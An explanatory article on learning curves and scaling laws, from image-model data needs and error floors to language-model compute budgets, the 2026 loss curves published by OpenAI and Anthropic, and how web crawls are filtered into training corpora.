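The formula that predicts scores best may be the worst for estimating how much data to collect. When Mahmood and colleagues fitted curves to results from only a tenth of ImageNet, an arctangent had the smallest average error, 3 points against 17 for the logarithm and 24 for the power law. But it estimated that reaching 67% would take 4.5 million images, five times as many as needed. An arctangent levels off quickly, so a fitted curve that is slightly too low near the target reaches it only with an enormous amount of data. The other three formulas usually underestimated the data needed. Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, fitting the curve again after each, and aiming a little above the target.

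No single formula fits every learning curve best. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) concludes that power laws often fit well but are not always better than the alternatives. In one study it covers, an exponential fitted best in 64 of 86 cases and a power law in 13.

### When pretraining improves and the task does not

Hestness and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of data. A pretrained model is usually used for a different task, where its performance may stop improving sooner.

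*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) collects more than 4,800 experiments from Google's work on image models with ten million to ten billion parameters, pretrained on JFT-300M or the full ImageNet collection. It compares each model's accuracy on the pretraining data with its accuracy on more than 20 other tasks. In most of these tests, the model learned the new task from only 1 to 25 labelled images per category.

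On most tasks, accuracy flattened while pretraining accuracy was still rising. The best models followed the curve

task error = k · (pretraining error)^α + e,

where e is the task error that would remain after perfect pretraining. With k = 0.5, α = 1 and e = 10%, for example, cutting the pretraining error from 60% to 40% cuts the task error from 40% to 30%, but it can never fall below 10%.

Abnar and colleagues found that e changed with the pretraining data and usually fell when the model got more labelled examples of the task. An error floor caused by bad labels or ambiguous pictures in the task would be the same whatever the model had learned before, so e is not such a floor, although it resembles one. It measures how much the pretraining data can help with a particular task.

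Performance levelled off earliest on bowel cancer tissue samples and aerial photographs of land use. On the tissue samples, a classifier that used the output of the network's fifth or sixth layer did better than one that used its last. The later layers had apparently specialised in distinguishing objects in web photographs, and further pretraining mostly improved those layers.

The 4,800 models came from projects with other aims, so Abnar and colleagues also ran controlled tests. They varied the share of JFT used from 2% to 100%, the size of the network and the number of epochs. Changing any of these moved the models along the same curve, so extra images helped a task only as far as they raised pretraining accuracy. Other training settings could move a model off the curve. For example, a tighter limit on the size of the final layer's parameters lowered accuracy on JFT but raised it on several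 tasks. The estimates of e depend on extending a fitted curve to 100% pretraining accuracy, far above what any real model reaches, so they have the weakness that Mahmood and colleagues describe.

### Rare concepts in image-text data

If rare situations keep a learning curve from falling quickly, models should do worst on the things they have seen least. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models trained on captioned images. Some were CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can then sort pictures into categories without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The others generate images from text.

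The researchers listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, such as "tench" or "brushing teeth". They searched for each concept in five training sets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They used a text index to search the captions and an image-tagging model to search the images, and counted the pairs in which both matched. They then compared these counts with the scores of 34 models.

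Across the concepts, scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of pictures. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a concept adds ten points, reaching the next ten takes 100,000 in total. The title's phrase "exponential data" refers to this relation, which Sun and colleagues also found for whole data sets.

Frequent concepts might score well only because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. Udandarao and colleagues therefore examined a model trained on a set of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. Scores fell sharply, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

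More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the training sets, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each set. The researchers collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. On these, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

The study compares different concepts, so part of the trend may arise because rare things are harder to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small brown snakes, however many pictures a model has seen. The result also concerns data gathered without targeting particular concepts, as in web crawls. Adding pictures of only the rare concepts would take far fewer images than multiplying the whole crawl.

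People also rarely mention spatial relations, negation or the order of events in captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports tests of 32 CLIP-type models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs. More data and larger models did not bring them near human performance on questions about these topics. The paper's conclusion that scale alone cannot solve this depends on extrapolating the fitted curves.

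### Small models, short training runs and real floors

A learning curve can flatten because the model is too small, training stopped too early, or the error has reached its lowest possible value. The curves look alike in all three cases, so researchers have to change the model or the length of training, while keeping the data fixed, to tell them apart.

In Hestness and colleagues' speech experiments, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped gaining accuracy at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters kept improving on far more audio, so the plateaus came from the smaller models' size rather than from the task.

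Recent image models show the same pattern at a much larger scale. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) summarises earlier work on vision transformers, in which large models kept improving with billions of images while small ones levelled off quickly. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), researchers at Meta trained models on web images without captions or labels, and performance on questions about pictures did not level off as the models grew to 7 billion parameters.

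With only a few thousand images, the advantage of a large model can disappear. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, trained five sizes of an object detector on about 900 to 9,000 images to find solar panels in drone photographs from Madagascar. Using all the images instead of half raised the smallest model's score by 0.007 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and that of a model ten times as large by 0.025. But no larger model beat the smallest by more than the variation between runs. The larger models were still catching up, and they might need many more images to outperform it.

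A short training run can make extra data look useless. In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained models to fill in missing measurements of gene activity in single cells. Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 200,000 cells barely changed the error (the scaling exponent was 0.002). But every run had 60,000 update steps, so the model saw each cell an eighth as often with the larger dataset. Kendiukhov rightly does not conclude that more data does not help.

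Anyone with a fixed training budget faces the same choice between showing the model many images once and showing it fewer images repeatedly. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that using fewer distinct images at the same budget can help, hurt or make little difference, depending on the data set. *UltraBench 2* (2026) explains that in large image models trained without labels, long training degrades the features that describe individual parts of an image. *DINOv3* (2025) describes such a model, which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.689 billion Instagram images. Its developers had to add a special term to the training objective to limit the damage.

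The clearest recent estimate of a floor comes from physics. Vigl and colleagues trained transformers to identify which particle had produced a jet, a spray of particles in a collider, using up to 100 million simulated jets. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the model and the data, as researchers do for language models:

loss = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of jets. The floor came out at 0.32 and β at 0.22. Once the model is large enough for its term to vanish, their fit for repeated passes over the data puts the loss at 100 million jets at about 0.42. Halving the remaining 0.10 would take about 23 times as many jets, or 2.3 billion. Repeated passes reached a given loss with fewer distinct jets but took about ten times the compute, and eventually the gains stopped or the models began to overfit.

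They then gave the model less information about each jet and fitted the curve again.

| Information per jet | Floor | β |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and momentum only, 40 particles | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| All 21 measurements, 10 particles | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| All 21 measurements, 40 particles | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| All 21 measurements, 128 particles | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The exponent hardly changed, but the floor fell by more than half. According to the fitted formulas, a model given the full information reaches a loss of 0.74 after roughly 150,000 jets, while a model given only direction and momentum would never reach that loss, however many jets it trained on. Solar panel detection gives a similar result. With all the training images, the smallest detector scored 0.422 on images 416 pixels wide and 0.459 on images 1,280 pixels wide, because the coarser images blur the texture that identifies a panel.

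Such a floor therefore depends on both the task and its inputs, and better measurements can lower it even when more examples cannot. Even the 0.32 may not be final. Vigl and colleagues used a fast, simplified simulation of the detector, and their models approached their limit sooner than those in a study by the ATLAS collaboration at CERN, which used a full simulation and a different kind of jet. Vigl and colleagues suspect that the simplified simulation itself limits how well any model can do.

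## Language models from 2020 to 2026: does more text still lower the loss?

Developers of language models rely on learning curves more than most, because a full-size training run is too expensive for trial and error. According to *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online textbook, they train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and commit a year of computing time based on its prediction for the full-size model. For several years these curves predicted that more text would lower the loss. By the end of 2024 many people in the field thought the supply of text was running out and pretraining had stalled. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures that can be used to check part of that belief.

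### Dividing a compute budget between parameters and text

With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on a lot. For a transformer, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

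In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute. Their fits implied that the best use of ten times the compute was to make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

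Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind contradicted this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so that a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. At the sizes then common, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The earlier team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, while the DeepMind team matched it to the run's length.

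DeepMind tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU knowledge test, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

One of the DeepMind team's three methods gave a formula of the same kind as the one for particle jets, with a floor, a term for the model and a term for the data:

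loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.336 + 410.7/D^0.283.

Suppose a developer can use 10^24 operations. The table shows three ways to use them and what the formula predicts for each. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 0.56 trillion | 0.057 | 0.195 | 1.941 |
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.084 | 0.139 | 1.914 |
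| 20 billion | 8.3 trillion | 0.141 | 0.091 | 1.921 |

The middle plan follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter (6 × N × 20N = 10^24 gives N = 91 billion). The largest model is trained on too little text for its size. The smallest model's loss is within 0.008 of the middle plan's, and it costs far less to run because it has less than a quarter of the parameters. A company with millions of users therefore has good reason to train a small model on a great deal of text. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

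With a hundred times the compute, or 10^26 operations, the rule gives about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.80, so the loss above the floor halves from 0.22 to 0.11.

### The case that text is running out

The best-known estimate of the text supply comes from Epoch AI. In the 2022 version of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

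They moved the date partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved about as good for training as curated collections of books and articles. Models can also improve when trained on the same text more than once, which the next section covers.

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, popularized the idea that a limited supply of data would constrain pretraining. He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel, said that the field had reached "peak data", and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, though he gave no loss figures. He suggested that agents, synthetic data, and more compute spent while a model is answering might come next.

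Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, and its reception seemed to confirm the argument. Users found it somewhat better at writing and less likely to make up facts, but smaller OpenAI models trained to reason step by step beat it at mathematics and programming. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API within five months. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that the pretraining approach "may be hitting a wall" and warned that the laws then being drafted assumed the opposite.

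The most recent assessment of scaling comes from the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, for which a panel of experts reviews the field every five years. According to the summary in Constantin (2026), *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling, meaning ever more compute and data, with the main advances of the past five years. It finds that new, high-quality data is now scarce and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. One of the twelve panel members is Peter Norvig, who helped make the case for large data sets in 2009.

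A shortage of new text is different from a halt in pretraining progress, though people who argue this way often confuse the two. The DeepMind formula roughly shows how they are related. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of 1.82. Training the same model on all 300 trillion tokens in the estimated stock would take twenty times the text and compute, and would lower the predicted loss to 1.77, a drop of less than 3%.

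This supports the pessimists in one respect, since anyone who only adds text can expect little from it. But it also means that running out of text would cost developers less than the fossil fuel comparison suggests. They would lose a gain that was already small. (The formula is four years old and describes 2022 training methods on web text, so only the rough size of the gain is worth taking from it.)

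It is also unclear how close developers are to the limit. Under the 20-token rule, a training budget of 10^26 operations requires 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. A model of 100 billion parameters trained with the same budget would need 167 trillion tokens, more than half of the stock. At a given budget, smaller and cheaper models need more text, so their developers run short sooner.

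### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, twelve days after the Stanford report appeared, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models, which are the models pretraining produces before any later training. All the models predicted the same text, which OpenAI had taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

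*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists many of the values behind the two companies' charts. The last column here converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the correct next token (e raised to minus the loss).

| Model | Released | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
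| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | unreleased | 0.732 | 48% |

According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

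In an analysis METR published two days after OpenAI's figures came out, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models and estimated from the data where the lines meet. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 would have taken about six and a half years.

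The factor of seven depends a good deal on the choice of trend lines. The steep part covers less than a year and is based on a handful of models. METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

The decline in the earlier period was also uneven. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out months apart, and then stayed almost level for nearly three years, so a straight line through the period averages a sudden drop with a long standstill. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice METR's slow rate and a quarter of its fast one. Whether 2026 counts as an acceleration or a recovery from a slump therefore depends on the starting point.

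### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, is now the company's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss of Anthropic's models since the first Claude. 机器之心 gives these values among others:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
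| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026, unreleased | 0.225 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measured their models on different data, so only the changes within each series are meaningful. The gap between 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that Claude predicts text better.

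机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a faster fall, but a less obvious one than at OpenAI. The table supports METR's more cautious reading. The loss fell by 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.031 a year from there to the unreleased model of November 2026. The second rate is about 1.7 times the first, far below METR's factor of seven for OpenAI.

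Between the first half of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by 15% (from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2) and OpenAI's by 16% (from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra). Anthropic's loss began falling well before OpenAI's, which had hardly moved by the end of 2025. METR's update also notes that OpenAI's loss was rather flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Percentages on different text are only loosely comparable, because the error floors may differ. Still, the similar declines suggest that part of OpenAI's sudden acceleration was catching up.

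### Possible reasons for the fall

Neither company published how many tokens or how much compute each model used, or what text it was trained on. Raschka takes OpenAI's curve as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but would like to see the same chart with compute in place of the date. Without that chart, the curves show that base models improved, but not how much of the improvement came from more text.

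A forum user called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that starts with OpenAI's failure to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is very close to the point where METR's two lines meet. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used the computing capacity that had built up for one or more larger runs. gw does not claim to be certain, but considers this the explanation that others have to beat. If it is right, the steep part of the curve is a one-off. The explanation combines better methods with more compute and does not separate their effects.

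In February 2025, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, well below that of other models released around that time. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss. OpenAI therefore had a base model at this level about a year before its main products reached it. A likely reason is cost, given what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5. If so, the flat stretch in the curve partly reflects which models OpenAI could afford to offer, and is only weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working.

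Kaplan's own explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. According to Kaplan, a model's loss is now a much better indicator of its ability than its total training compute. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training all need it. Progress can therefore still take a lot of compute even when the final run uses fewer operations.

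Under a budget of 10^26 operations, a model trained on more tokens has to be smaller. Anthropic therefore can't have scaled up model size and training text together without limit, which makes better methods or better-chosen text a more plausible cause of the steady fall in its models' loss.

The size of the fall in OpenAI's loss also makes it unlikely that more text of the same kind caused most of it. By the DeepMind formula, training on the entire stock of public text would lower the loss of a 400-billion-parameter model by about 2.4%, while OpenAI's loss on its own code fell by 16%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the formula was fitted to web text and code has a different loss floor, but the difference is large enough to support the conclusion.

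More text of a different kind could have lowered the loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that OpenAI measures loss on code and that developers have emphasized code more in training recent models. A model trained on twice as much code and the same amount of everything else will predict OpenAI's codebase better without improving much on other text. Raschka, who is far more impressed by the curve, expects developers to keep adjusting the share of code in the training mix, among other things.

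In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on three mixes of data (web pages, code, and miscellaneous text), all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, so open models that predict code better mostly predict other text better too, and the choice of mix made little difference to his main result. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI may have shifted its mix towards code more than the developers of open models did.

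Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI concedes the held-out set is small. The main risk is probably that a small sample of one company's code is a poor guide to text in general. Chance is probably a smaller problem, because all the models predicted the same code, as in the paired comparisons on ImageNet.

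The change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) matters more for the early part of the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its figures for this. Suppose a model's penalties over a whole file add up to 910. If the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.91 per token. If the new one cuts it into 950, an equally good model has a loss of 0.96, because each token carries more information. The switch could therefore hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the standstill look longer than it was. It could explain the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again, to one with shorter tokens. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting his losses to make them independent of the tokenizer.

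Loss also depends on training details that matter little to users. 机器之心 summarises several examples from Kaplan's post, such as how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, extra terms in the training objective, and a mismatch between the format of the training and test data. Any of these could make a base model's loss look worse with little effect on the finished product. Kaplan raises this because Pachocki had proposed that each developer adopt common limits on loss and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A developer could stay within such a limit by making its loss look worse. The same details can also change the loss unintentionally, which is a reason not to read much into changes of a few thousandths.

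### Gains in ability at the same loss

The capabilities of OpenAI's models improved rapidly during the years when their loss stayed flat. The next table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
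| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so it doesn't change the loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 133 and 140.5 on the index.

The table also helps to explain why GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had reasoning training, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of better pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher, which is a real gain. But reasoning training had already given o1 a gain of more than fifteen points, using a base model with the same loss as GPT-4o. People who saw GPT-4.5 as evidence that pretraining had stopped improving models were comparing it with reasoning training, a faster way to improve them that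 had arrived only a few months earlier.

Epoch AI dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Since then the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI warns that within the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, let models spend more compute on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. One of the report's four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

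In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in its trend at that time. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Better use of long answers can raise benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models. Models can write as much as they need in the tests behind both indices, so the indices would combine the two kinds of progress. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that such notes go through less review than its reports.

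A rough calculation suggests another possible reason. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and raised the index by ten points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have raised the index by about 50 points. It rose by only 27, from 149 to 176.4, and further reinforcement learning presumably contributed to that gain. One pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public configurations. But one would expect such a shortfall if the 2026 models had improved more on code than on other things, as Ord suspects, or if each further reduction in loss added less ability than the one before.

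How much of recent progress depends on lower loss is the question behind Ivanov's study, which covers reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date:

score = a − b × loss + c × date.

The coefficient c, the gain per year among models whose base models predict text equally well, is estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (35% to 75%) would have been possible without any reduction in loss. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

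By this estimate, roughly half of the progress in open models was associated with better pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining can no longer improve models. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss, as in Pachocki's proposal, could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushed developers to put all their resources into later training.

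The estimate fits three coefficients to only 19 models, and it uses release date as a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months. A newer model may, for instance, come from a better-funded developer. Restricting the analysis to a single developer's models can change the result noticeably, though 52% lies within the margin of error of every variant Ivanov tried. Ivanov's losses, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, also come from finished models whose developers had changed the text, compute and training method together.

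## Selecting training data compared with adding more of it

A small-scale experiment from September 2026 measured separately how much models had gained from better text and from better training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, its two researchers picked one public text corpus and one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings), with the recipes running from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and corpus, so that a 2019 network could learn from 2025 text and vice versa.

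The researchers used compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations and tried several model sizes at each. They compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss was unsuitable for this comparison because a model predicts text best when that text resembles its training data. They expressed progress as a gain in compute efficiency. If a model needs 10^19 operations to reach some score with the old corpus and 10^18 with the new one, the new corpus brings a tenfold gain.

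At 10^19 operations, newer text brought a 12.0-fold gain over the six years, and newer recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were largely additive. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores.

The researchers estimate that changing both the text and the recipe yields a compute gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is less than the 44-fold gain found by multiplying the separate gains, 12-fold for the text and 3.7-fold for the recipe. Each gain depends on the score at which it is measured, so a developer who already has the newest text should not expect the full 3.7-fold gain from the newest recipe.

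By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, already had about 9 billion tokens. The supply of text did not limit training at this scale even in 2019, so the 12-fold gain must come mostly from the choice of training text.

The choice of test probably affected the result. The Pile, a corpus that added patents, medical papers, program code and parliamentary debates, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because such text helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. The experiment also used about ten million times less computation than a training run of 10^26 operations. The researchers suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They add that newer recipes may have been useful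 mainly for stopping very large training runs from breaking down, which cannot be measured with small models.

### How a web crawl becomes a training corpus

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a collection of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. The best-documented account of turning it into training text is *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Hugging Face. To judge each cleaning step, the team trained models of 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their training text and compared them on eight benchmarks.

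| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extract the text, then drop adult sites, non-English pages and very repetitive pages | 36 trillion |
| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Apply further rules about the form of a page | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
| Keep only pages that a classifier rates as educational | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

Extraction means getting the article out of a web page's code. Common Crawl supplies already extracted text, but it is full of menus and standard notices. Penedo and colleagues extracted the text again from the raw pages with a better tool, and models trained on it scored higher.

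The web holds many copies of the same page, often with small changes. To find them, Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash. It breaks a page into every run of five consecutive words, applies a scrambling function that turns each run into a number, and records the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the share s of their word runs that they have in common. FineWeb's version repeats this with 112 different functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of 8, and calls two pages duplicates if they agree on all 8 numbers in any group. The probability of that is

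1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

Two pages that share half their word sequences have a 5% chance of being counted as duplicates. The chance rises to 77% for pages that share three-quarters and 99.96% for pages that share nine-tenths. The exponents therefore set a fairly sharp threshold without requiring a comparison of every pair of pages.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working backwards from the newest. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them did little better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. From one 2013 snapshot, the procedure had kept about 31 billion tokens and discarded 460 billion. After the researchers removed duplicates within the discarded text, a model trained on it beat one trained on the kept text, which had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that recur across snapshots are probably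 better on average than pages that appear once, so deleting every repeated page from the older snapshots leaves the worst ones. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately avoided the problem.

Other evidence on the value of deduplication is also mixed. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) removed every passage that shared 100 characters with another and found no improvement on 19 language tasks. They note that a 2021 paper by Katherine Lee and others, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that deduplication improved text prediction but did not test such tasks. Deduplication may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as making models less likely to memorise passages.

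The next step applies simple rules, such as dropping pages that contain the filler text "lorem ipsum". Penedo and colleagues looked for more rules by collecting over 50 statistics on the good and the bad text from the 2013 snapshot and checking where the two differed. They found 16 candidate rules this way and kept three after test runs. One drops pages on which at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

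Classifiers go further by scoring each page. For FineWeb-Edu, the language model Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The researchers then trained a small, fast classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, while one trained on the same amount of FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

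DataComp-LM, another project from 2024, defined good text differently. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that DataComp-LM's classifier learned from machine-written answers to instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, with random web pages as bad examples. The project's cleaned corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its pool, or less than 2%.

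More recent corpora include GneissWeb, Ultra-FineWeb and AICC, all from 2025. According to *UltraX* (2026), Ultra-FineWeb filters FineWeb again, and AICC focuses on better extraction. *UltraX* itself proposes editing pages with small programs instead of only keeping or dropping them. Two other projects merge steps that FineWeb kept separate. *ReScraper* (2026) combines extraction with cleaning, and *CuraWeb* (2026) optimises quality, redundancy and diversity together.

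*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which scores pages with ten of these classifiers, points out that a quality score only predicts how useful a page will be for pretraining, and that developers judge usefulness by benchmark results. A classifier trained to favour school lessons therefore helps most on tests that resemble school exams. Penedo and colleagues found that their FineWeb model predicted general web pages and Reddit posts better than their FineWeb-Edu model, while the FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code.

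### What a well-chosen subset can do

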